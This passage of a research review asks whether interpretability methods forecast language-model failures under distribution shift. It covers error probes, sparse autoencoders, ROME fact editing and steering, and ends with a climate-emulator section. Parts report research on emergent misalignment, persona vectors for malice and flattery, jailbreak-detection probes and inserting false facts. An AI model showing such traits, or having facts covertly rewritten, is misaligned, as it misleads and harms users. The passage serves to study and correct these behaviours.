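Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in which activations it uses and how it uses them. To separate these two differences, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, at the location of the causal variable. Training the probe there instead of at the last token raised its AUC from 0.61 to 0.81 on Chinese names and from 0.44 to 0.67 on the reworded name task, but only from 0.63 to 0.69 on the new currency symbol. For exam questions and Harry Potter, the causal variable is at the last token, and the two probes scored about the same.

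This is fairly direct evidence that knowing the mechanism helps, because the ordinary probe had the same training labels and lacked only the information about where in the network to look. Many places in the network predicted errors well on familiar prompts, but few still did on shifted prompts, and those few were mostly the same places that affected the answer.

However, a variable that affects the output predicts errors only if the model's mistakes also show up in it. Some activations in early layers had strong effects on the output but predicted errors badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

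This also helps explain the small advantage on exam questions. The known mechanism covers how the model finds the position of its chosen option and then outputs the matching letter, but not how it determines which option is true. The questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and a model that has learned something false about treaties can choose the wrong option and still output the matching letter. On familiar exam questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79.

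The distracting option, on which counterfactual simulation did come out ahead, read "The correct answer is A". It probably interferes with the choice of a letter more than with knowledge of the subject, so the known part of the mechanism is also the part under strain. (The researchers removed questions whose answer really was A.)

### A warning about an answer already given

Every score in this study comes from running the model on the shifted input. A score can therefore flag a particular answer as likely to be wrong, but by the standard of the first section it isn't a forecast from familiar data. Until the model has been run on questions with prices in pounds, the method can't predict whether it will get 5% or 50% of them wrong.

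Still, the mechanism and its location came entirely from familiar examples, and the method needs no labelled errors from the shifted data. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't need wrong answers from the familiar data either. Its main drawback is that each check with k solved examples takes about k times as much computation as producing the answer, which is why Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

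The value of a warning also depends on how rare errors are. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes methods easier to compare but is unlike normal use. In a balanced set of 100 answers, a threshold that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers would raise 40 true alarms and 10 false ones. When the model is 96% accurate, as on the longer Harry Potter passages, 100 answers contain 4 errors, and the same threshold would raise about 3 true alarms and 19 false ones.

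### Probes built on sparse autoencoder features

To find the causal variables above, someone first had to propose an account of each task. Sparse autoencoders could avoid this step because they break activations into features without reference to any task. Researchers hoped that a probe built on a few meaningful features would transfer to new data better than one that could use anything in the activation, including accidental cues.

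*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretable features make a reading of a model's internals more robust, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and mainly Google's Gemma-2-9B. The probes detect properties of the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They don't predict whether the model will make a mistake, but the comparison is still relevant to probes that do.

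Eight of the datasets had shifted test sets of 300 examples each. Two of these sets were harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests, three changed the language, and three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The baseline, a linear probe trained on the raw activations with logistic regression, outperformed the autoencoder probe overall on the shifted data. Autoencoder probes also gave no consistent benefit when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

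Accidental cues were part of the problem. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the probe's eight features included one for mentions of living rooms and one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. The researchers had a language model rank the features by relevance and kept only the top one. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for an entailment task. For a task about whether historical figures were politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features. Readable labels therefore helped the researchers find bad cues afterwards, but did not stop the probe from using them.

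In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result on a more practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested the probes out of distribution on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Plain linear probes performed nearly perfectly, and the autoencoder probes did worse. Partly because of this, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders.

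Both teams had reasons to want the opposite result. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that early results for autoencoders repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement vanished each time they worked harder on the baseline. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared several kinds of probe and language-model monitor on shifted data. An even simpler method, a classifier based on word counts that doesn't use a model's activations, was one of two that scored significantly above chance over seven tasks.

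One explanation is that the features autoencoders find are often not the ones the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of them. The features can also change with the data used to train the autoencoder. These findings are compatible with the results for causal variables, because the two methods select for different things. Huang and colleagues chose directions by testing their effect on the output, whereas an autoencoder learns features by reconstructing activations, which doesn't favour features that determine an answer.

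### Whether a correct answer will survive a changed problem

All of these probes had access to the model's activations on the shifted text. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that removed that access. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it. They must predict whether the model would still succeed on changed versions of the problem, without seeing those versions.

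Mathematicians wrote a symbolic template for each problem so that new versions can be generated. A triangle problem, for example, becomes a short program that takes three side lengths and computes the answer. Some versions rephrase the problem, rename its variables, move the same mathematics to another setting, or add typos or irrelevant information. Experts also made subtler edits, some of which make the problem unsolvable, and the model should notice that it can't be solved. The accuracy of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, fell from 100% to 10% on one problem when experts made it unsolvable. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% on another problem when only the wording changed.

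The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 secret ones for the final test. Entrants can use weights, activations, word probabilities or any other statistics, so the challenge also tests whether methods that use a model's internals do better than those that don't. One track covers all models, and the other only those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Two baselines suggest how hard predicting wrong answers is. A probe on the last token of the problem reached 58.37% accuracy, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached 69.23%, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures are for one model and vary between subsets of the data, by about 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively. The probe needs only the question, but the classifier also needs the model's reasoning.

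Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists the workshop for 11 December. The most detailed results so far are in one team's report on its entries, which gives their scores on the hidden validation problems used for the provisional leaderboards.

### An entry that predicts difficulty

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* that the labels hardly depended on the model. The labels agreed in all 20 cases where two of the four small models had a label for the same problem. So the researchers set out to predict the difficulty of the problem, which they defined as how long a reference model reasons about it.

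They trained linear probes to predict this length from each model's activations on the problem text, using 497 other olympiad problems and no robustness labels. They classified an answer as robust if the predicted length was below a threshold. This was right for 10 of 14 validation cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same verdict for a given model was right for 9 and 12. Flipping a coin for each case would do at least as well as the probe about one time in eleven on either set, so these scores are weak evidence by themselves.

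The difference is clearer on the 34 labelled cases for small models that the organisers had released. The probe was right on 28, a rule based only on the length of the problem text on 24, and the fixed verdicts on 18. But the team had used those cases to decide that easy problems should count as robust, so they are not a clean test. A word-count model trained to predict the same reasoning lengths ranked the cases almost as well as the probe, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.88. The probe was much better at predicting the difficulty of new problems, which shows that the activations hold more information about difficulty than word counts do, but not that the extra information helps to forecast robustness.

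The probe also does not describe a mechanism. When the researchers pushed one model's activations along the probe's direction, the predicted reasoning length changed but the actual length did not. They tried only one layer and one size of push, so a larger intervention might have had an effect. On current evidence, the probe resembles the sign-matching heads in the bracket networks, which predicted a rule without helping to carry it out.

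Such signs can fail in a new population, as this one did on MATH, a set of easier competition problems. On 137 labelled cases, the probe's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35, so harder problems were now more robust. Most of the MATH labels depended on versions that moved the problem to a different setting, and 88% of the easiest problems had such versions, compared with 45% of the hardest. Easy problems therefore had more chances to fail. The original pattern returned on the 39 problems without these versions, but the team chose that subset only after seeing the reversal.

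Ishraq and colleagues also tried richer methods and list twenty hypotheses they rejected. The candidate that did best in their own tests, a measure of how familiar the problem text is to the model, had an AUC of 0.87 there but got 4 of 14 hidden cases right. Rewriting the problem and checking whether the model's answers agreed, a form of trial run, did no better than chance. They also found that the organisers' 58% for the probe baseline came from picking the best layer after seeing the results. The average over layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer without looking at the test data gave 55.2%. Most of their own tests had too little data to detect effects of the size they observed, so the rejections are weak evidence against the hypotheses.

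The labels may limit how much any account of the model's reasoning can predict. In a small sample of olympiad problems, the version that most often decided the label had a contradictory premise added by an expert. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, one of the four small models, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts at similar problems, and in 44% of the attempts it gave the answer to the original problem. A researcher could understand exactly how the model solves the original problem and still be unable to predict this, because solving the original never requires the model to check whether the premises are consistent.

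## Edits to language models as tests of an explanation

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing the part of the model it describes. If the explanation is correct, they should be able to predict how the edit will change the model's behaviour, including on inputs they did not use to find the part.

Suppose again that a network doubles its input X and then adds one, so it outputs 31 at X = 15. Someone who thinks the first step does the doubling can change that step to triple X, and should then get 46. If X also reaches the second step, as early information usually does in a transformer, they would also get 46 by leaving the first step alone and making the second step add X + 1. An edit can therefore succeed in a place where the network never did the original computation. The claim that the explanation predicted where or on which inputs an edit would work needs its own evidence, beyond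 the edit's success.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Most of the evidence comes from attempts to rewrite single facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, holds facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown":

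1. The first run is normal, and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the second run they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the third run they add the same noise but restore one activation from the first run, at one layer and one position in the text.

The effect of the restored activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring the activation raises it to 0.40, the effect is about 0.40.

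Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and little came from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject's name and output what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention in later layers then carries this information to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact equally well.

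### Writing in a new fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix W in a middle MLP as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, identifies the subject, and the product Wk, the value, carries the subject's properties. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key k\* by averaging the relevant activation over several short texts that end in "Space Needle".
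2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing as little as possible how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that it returns v\* when it receives k\*.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which depends on how much k overlaps with k\*.

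As a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself, and let the edit make the key (1, 0) return (3, 2). The key (0, 1) does not overlap with the edited key, so it still returns (0, 1). The key (1, 1) does overlap, and it now returns (3, 3) instead of (1, 1). On this account, an edit should disturb facts whose keys resemble the edited key and leave other facts unchanged.

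Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with thousands of false facts. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in all or nearly all cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the target facts just as reliably, but the old answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of the similar subjects.

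The researchers then tried the edit at every layer and position. It worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and edits in the middle layers, around layer 18, carried over best to new wordings. Tracing had pointed to roughly the same region, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

The agreement held for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it also held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where its tracing effect is larger.

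They measured an edit's success by its rewrite score,

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores they could explain from the layer edited, the tracing effect or both.

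| Information used | Variation in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are slightly weaker evidence against tracing than they appear. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so little variation was left for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they used reworded prompts, a second model, a second dataset and other editing methods.

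They also tried edits that seem closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. For these edits, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which almost copies the tracing procedure.

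Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold a fact. If so, a successful edit to a layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. The doubling network had the same problem, since two different edits produced 46. ROME works on the prompts it targets, but tracing did not predict which layer it would work in for a given fact.

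### Facts that follow from an edit

If an edit changes what a model knows, the consequences of the new fact should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, wrote test questions for several thousand edits. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, for example, then:

- the brother should have Prince as a sibling
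- a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should take the brother into account
- so should a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- the edit should hold for "Prince Roger Nelson"
- Prince should keep his other siblings
- his mother should stay the same

The test included only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge. Average accuracy was still only 38–66%, depending on the model and method. With ROME on GPT-2, accuracy was 26.5% for logical consequences and about 38% for questions that combine the new fact with another one. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", outscored ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another.

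These failures are strong evidence against ROME as a way to update a model, but weaker evidence against the lookup account. If the model retrieves facts when it reads a subject's name, an edit made for "Prince" could easily leave unchanged the answer to a question that mentions only the founder of Paisley Park. The edit should carry over to other names for him, and accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with the order reversed need separate edits.

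The lookup account can also explain a more surprising result. In GPT-2, only 37.6% of the unrelated facts about an edited subject survived a ROME edit. ROME replaces the whole vector that carries the subject's properties, so editing the subject's sibling may damage stored information about the subject's mother. But this explanation came after the result, and nobody had used the account to predict which of the six tests would fail.

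### Edits in ordinary use

Edited models often fail to give even the edited fact in realistic tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to give the right answers and asked again. On Llama-2-7B-chat, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

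The main reason is that earlier tests gave the model help that no user could give. As the model produced "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", for example, testers fed it each correct piece of the name before asking for the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. In a controlled comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 95.4% with the cut-off and 47.8% when the output continued until the model ended it. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or contradicted it. One replied that April Fools' Day ended on "April 1st", then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

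Successive edits also interfere with each other. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on all three models tested. The average over all methods was 9.3%, and the best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

The same fine-tuning method slightly outperformed ROME on single edits to Llama-2, at 61.1% to 58.5%. That method doesn't rely on ROME's theory that a weight matrix acts as a table of keys and values, so ROME's success rate is no particular evidence for the theory.

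### Choosing a place to edit from the steps of recall

Causal tracing measures only how a component affects the final answer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from a fuller account of how a model recalls an athlete's sport. In the lookup stage, some MLPs add the sport to the model's internal representation of the athlete. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer in the required form.

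If this account is right, changing the extraction stage may produce a new answer to the familiar question but leave the old fact in the model, where other kinds of question can still elicit it. Changing the lookup stage should alter the fact for every kind of question. Guo and colleagues also reasoned that tracing would tend to select extraction components, because those have the most direct effect on the output.

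They tested this on three models with seven to nine billion weights each. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read the athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give a wrong sport. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in places chosen by tracing or at random, and they also fine-tuned the whole model.

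The edits were trained on one fixed sentence, "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of", and tested with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup stage held up better than the others, as predicted, and edits guided by tracing were often no better than training the whole model. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would come back. Fewer came back after lookup edits. The lookup stage consists of MLPs, but editing randomly chosen MLPs did not work as well, so the choice of MLPs matters.

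Of the studies of factual editing, this one comes closest to showing that an explanation can predict where an edit will work. The researchers used an account of the model's intermediate steps to choose where to edit, and tested the edits on a kind of question they had not used to make them. The study also helps to explain Hase and colleagues' result. They tested a method that tracks only the output, and measured success mainly on the original question, where an edit succeeds almost anywhere in the model.

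### Which other facts will an edit disturb?

The formula for the ROME edit implies that damage should spread to facts with similar keys. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) use a related idea to forecast the damage before editing the model. For each fact, they record the activation at the last token of the subject's name, at the deepest layer that earlier tracing work had linked to facts. They then compute the cosine of the angle between two facts' activations, which is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A high cosine indicates that editing one fact may disturb the other, even if the facts are unrelated.

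They tested the forecast on 1,000 pairs of facts, with three models and five editing methods. The rank correlation between the cosine and the size of the disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. An older method, which compares the weight changes that training on each fact would produce, reached only 0.31 to 0.69. Pairs with a cosine below about 0.7 hardly affected each other. Above that, the disturbance tended to grow quickly, though with many exceptions. For example, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a cosine of 0.88 in GPT-2 XL, but editing the model to make London the capital of Denmark barely changed how strongly it associated Sweden with Stockholm.

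Three things make the correlations somewhat less convincing. Baser and colleagues selected the pairs to cover a wide range of observed disturbances, which usually produces a higher correlation than a random sample would. For Llama-3, their main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 with one measure of disturbance, but their layer-by-layer analysis gives 0.62 to 0.71 for what should be the same measure and pairs. Finally, both methods they compare use the model's internals, but a simple count of shared words might also do well, since "The capital of Denmark is" and "The capital of Sweden is" differ by one word.

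The forecast also depends very little on causal tracing. Picking the layer a third of the way through the model, without tracing, gave correlations within 1.5 percentage points of those from the best layer. The forecast seems to depend on how similar the two facts' representations are somewhere in that region. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and their score as an indicator of risk.

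### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

Some edits aim to change how a model generalises, which is more ambitious than changing a fact. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a classifier that had learned a shortcut. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

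Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers on this data. They looked at the texts that activated each feature, judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. They call this procedure SHIFT. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so the answers of a classifier that ignored gender would predict gender correctly only half the time.

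| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using labelled test data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using labelled test data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
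| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although it was trained on no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. Another method, which makes the classifier base its predictions on named concepts, reached 83.3% accuracy.

The edit clearly worked. The human judgements were also predictions, because people decided which features were shortcuts without using results from the balanced data. Removing neurons worked much less well, even with the help of labelled test data, which strengthens the case for the features. Sparse autoencoders did better here than as probes, perhaps because removing bad cues is easier than supplying all the good ones.

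But the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew what the shortcut was. SHIFT could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but this experiment didn't test that. The comparison also omits deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, which anyone who suspected gender could have done without examining the model's internals, and removing 55 features at random.

### Blocking a concept during training

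SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already learned a shortcut. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning one. They look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they replace each activation h with h − Πh, where Πh is the part of h that lies along those directions. Training can then reduce the model's errors only by using information outside those directions.

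One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Blocking the chosen concepts made such answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the coding task. The method doesn't need examples of the unrelated questions that lead to harmful answers.

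This is strong evidence that the blocked directions contribute to the unwanted generalisation. It is more limited evidence that understanding a model's mechanisms can forecast such a failure, because other researchers had already discovered emergent misalignment by testing models, and the experiment tested a repair for it. Someone also had to decide which concepts to block, which is easier when they know what went wrong.

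### Forecasting a change of character from training data

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) went further towards prediction in *Persona Vectors*. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. They focused on malice, flattery and the tendency to make things up. To find the vector for flattery, they prompted the model to flatter and then to avoid flattery, and subtracted the average activations for the non-flattering answers from the average for the flattering ones.

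"Persona Vectors" reports fine-tuning two models, of seven and eight billion weights, on many datasets. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more the model showed that trait, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.86 when the vector was for a different trait, so the relationship was only partly specific to the trait. But this measurement requires the fine-tuned model, and anyone who has that model can also test its behavior directly by asking it questions.

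The forecast proper uses only the training data and the original model. Let y be an answer in the dataset, y′ the answer that the original model would have given to the same prompt, a(·) the average activation over an answer, and v the trait's vector, scaled to length one. The score for the dataset is the average of

(a(y) − a(y′)) · v.

If the answers in the dataset average 5 along the flattery vector and the model's own answers average 2, the score is 3, and fine-tuning should make the model flatter more. Datasets with higher scores did produce more of the trait. Subtracting the model's own average matters because fine-tuning on flattering answers changes little in a model that already flatters.

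The obvious alternative to scoring training data with the vector is to read the data. Chen and colleagues had a language model remove answers that openly showed a trait from collections of real conversations. Training on the high-scoring answers that remained still shifted the model towards the trait more than training on a random selection did, so the vector had picked up something that the filtering missed. This is one of the few comparisons in which internals add to a sensible behavioural baseline, and the prediction is made before the model is trained. However, it covers the trait in general and does not predict which questions will bring it out.

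Reading the data may also work better when the search is more systematic. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model applies a learned behaviour in the wrong place. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. One of the paper's tools finds such failures without access to the model's internals. It generates prompts with varied combinations of properties, such as formal wording or a technical subject, and concentrates on the combinations that produce failures. Most of the failures persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts.

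A second tool searches the training data for the same properties. Murray and colleagues traced many failures of Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, to accidental patterns in that data, such as a style of question that mostly appeared with one kind of answer. They started from failures they had already found, so these explanations came after the fact. But unlike a persona vector, such a pattern also specifies which prompts should trigger the behaviour.

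### Steering works on some inputs and not others

Researchers can also use a vector like Chen and colleagues' to change a model while it runs, which is called steering. They add a multiple of the vector v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv, and the model should then show more of the trait. If v represents only flattery, a larger α should make every answer more flattering.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built steering vectors for dozens of concepts and measured their effects on each test question separately. The effects varied a great deal, and for some concepts the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of the questions. Researchers usually report the average effect, which hides this variation. Part of the variation came from irrelevant properties of the questions, such as which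 label the intended answer had. Many vectors still worked when the researchers changed the prompt around the questions, but several failed under ordinary changes.

A vector can shift a model's behaviour on average even when its effect on a given question is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues list this inconsistency among the reasons why fixes based on interpretability often fail. Two others are that changing one feature tends to affect several behaviours, and that several features can appear to control the same behaviour.

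Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues on refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmful requests. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations from chat conversations contained a feature for refusal, but this result did not carry over when the same model's inputs were ordinary web text. Someone who planned to control refusal with the feature could not have learned from the conversations alone that it would be missing elsewhere.

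## Global climate emulators under unfamiliar warming and carbon dioxide

Climate scientists often need predictions for conditions that nobody has measured, such as an atmosphere with four times today's carbon dioxide. Physics-based climate models can simulate these conditions but need a lot of computing, so researchers train emulators to imitate them. Emulators are easier to test under distribution shift than language models because their inputs include a few physical quantities that researchers can change one at a time. Researchers can also often check an emulator's predictions against a physics-based model, though that model has its own errors.

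### Stepping the atmosphere forward

ACE, the Ai2 Climate Emulator, comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its developers have published its failures along with its successes, which makes it possible to follow one case through several versions. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2*, describe the second version. It represents the atmosphere by temperature, moisture and wind in eight layers on a grid of one degree, about 100 km, together with a few surface quantities. From this state xₜ and four outside conditions, it computes the state six hours later:

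xₜ₊₆ₕ = F(xₜ, sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight, CO₂).

F is a neural network with 450 million weights. It also outputs rainfall and the flows of radiation and heat at the top and bottom of the atmosphere. Hand-written corrections then ensure that the step doesn't create or destroy air or water. The corrected result becomes the input for the next step. An 81-year run takes about 118,000 steps, although F is trained to predict only two steps ahead.

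Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained one version of the emulator on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. They trained another on SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from a US government laboratory, run with the sea temperatures of 1940 to 2020. Both versions followed the historical climate closely. Over the 81 years, the yearly global air temperatures from the ERA5 version had an R² of 0.93 against the real record, where 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of SHiELD with identical sea temperatures matched each other with an R² of 0.97. Accuracy was similar in the ten years that the researchers had kept out of training. The researchers warn in the abstract that the emulator's responses to changing sea temperature and carbon dioxide separately are "not entirely realistic", a problem that does not show up in these results.

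### Two inputs that rise together

Carbon dioxide and sea temperature both rose between 1940 and 2020. Over the ocean, air temperature stays close to the sea temperature that the emulator receives as an input. Over land, the emulator has to infer air temperature, and either input, carbon dioxide or sea temperature, could explain the warming in the training record.

As a made-up example, suppose that for every 1 K (1 °C) of sea warming in the record, carbon dioxide rises by one unit and the land warms by 1.5 K. Many rules for land warming would then fit the record perfectly.

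| Rule for land warming | In the record: sea +1 K, CO₂ +1 | Sea +1 K, CO₂ fixed | Sea +4 K, CO₂ fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × sea | 1.5 K | 1.5 K | 6 K |
| 0.75 × sea + 0.75 × CO₂ | 1.5 K | 0.75 K | 3 K |
| 1.5 × CO₂ | 1.5 K | 0 K | 0 K |
| 2 × CO₂ − 0.5 × sea | 1.5 K | −0.5 K | −2 K |

This is the two-number problem from the first section with physical quantities. In the real atmosphere, a warmer sea warms the land even if carbon dioxide stays the same, so the first rule is the closest to the truth. As before, knowing the training data is enough to expect errors, but not to predict whether the emulator's land would warm too little, stay the same or cool.

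### Land that cools when the sea warms

One standard experiment in climate science warms the sea surface everywhere by 4 K and leaves carbon dioxide at its historical level. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that when ACE2's developers ran this experiment with the emulator, the air over the ocean warmed only slightly and the air over land cooled. It also describes a later finding by Bosong Zhang and Timothy Merlis that the warming was too weak at every height. Rainfall still changed in a surprisingly realistic way, so checking rainfall alone would have missed the failure.

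A milder experiment keeps the observed sea temperatures but fixes carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. In this experiment, the version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD warmed by about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than SHiELD itself.

*Stochastic Climate Emulation at Reduced Cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, November 2026) presents a heavily redesigned emulator that still has this problem. It has a tenth as many weights as ACE2, usually steps forward a day at a time, and includes random variation so that repeated runs give a range of outcomes. With all inputs as observed, it tracks the warming since 1940 with an error of 0.05 K. When the researchers held carbon dioxide at its 1940 value and left everything else as observed, the global warming trend for 1980–2019 fell to roughly half of the real one, and the land was much too cool. They conclude that the emulator uses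 carbon dioxide as a shortcut for the warming of the land, and they advise against using it to separate the effects of the two inputs.

Anyone who knew about the earlier versions could have predicted this failure from the training data alone. The redesign changed the network's size, time step and training objective, but the network still learned from the same historical record and still failed in the same way, which suggests that the record is the main cause.

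The emulator did better in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather. Extra carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere by radiating heat to space, and the record includes a cooling trend there. In the runs with fixed carbon dioxide this trend disappeared, as it should. McGibbon and colleagues take this to confirm that the emulator has learned a qualitatively correct response. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because carbon dioxide is the main cause of stratospheric cooling, so a network that attributed too much of every trend to carbon dioxide would also get the stratosphere right.

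### A new climate within weeks

In all of these tests the sea temperature was an input. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) let it respond to the atmosphere by coupling ACE2 to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer of water. Its temperature T changes according to

ρCh · dT/dt = F + Q,

where ρ, C and h are the water's density, heat capacity and depth, F is the heat arriving from the atmosphere and Q is a fixed allowance for ocean currents. The training data came from SHiELD simulations that had settled into equilibrium with one, two and four times a reference level of carbon dioxide (the concentration in 1997).

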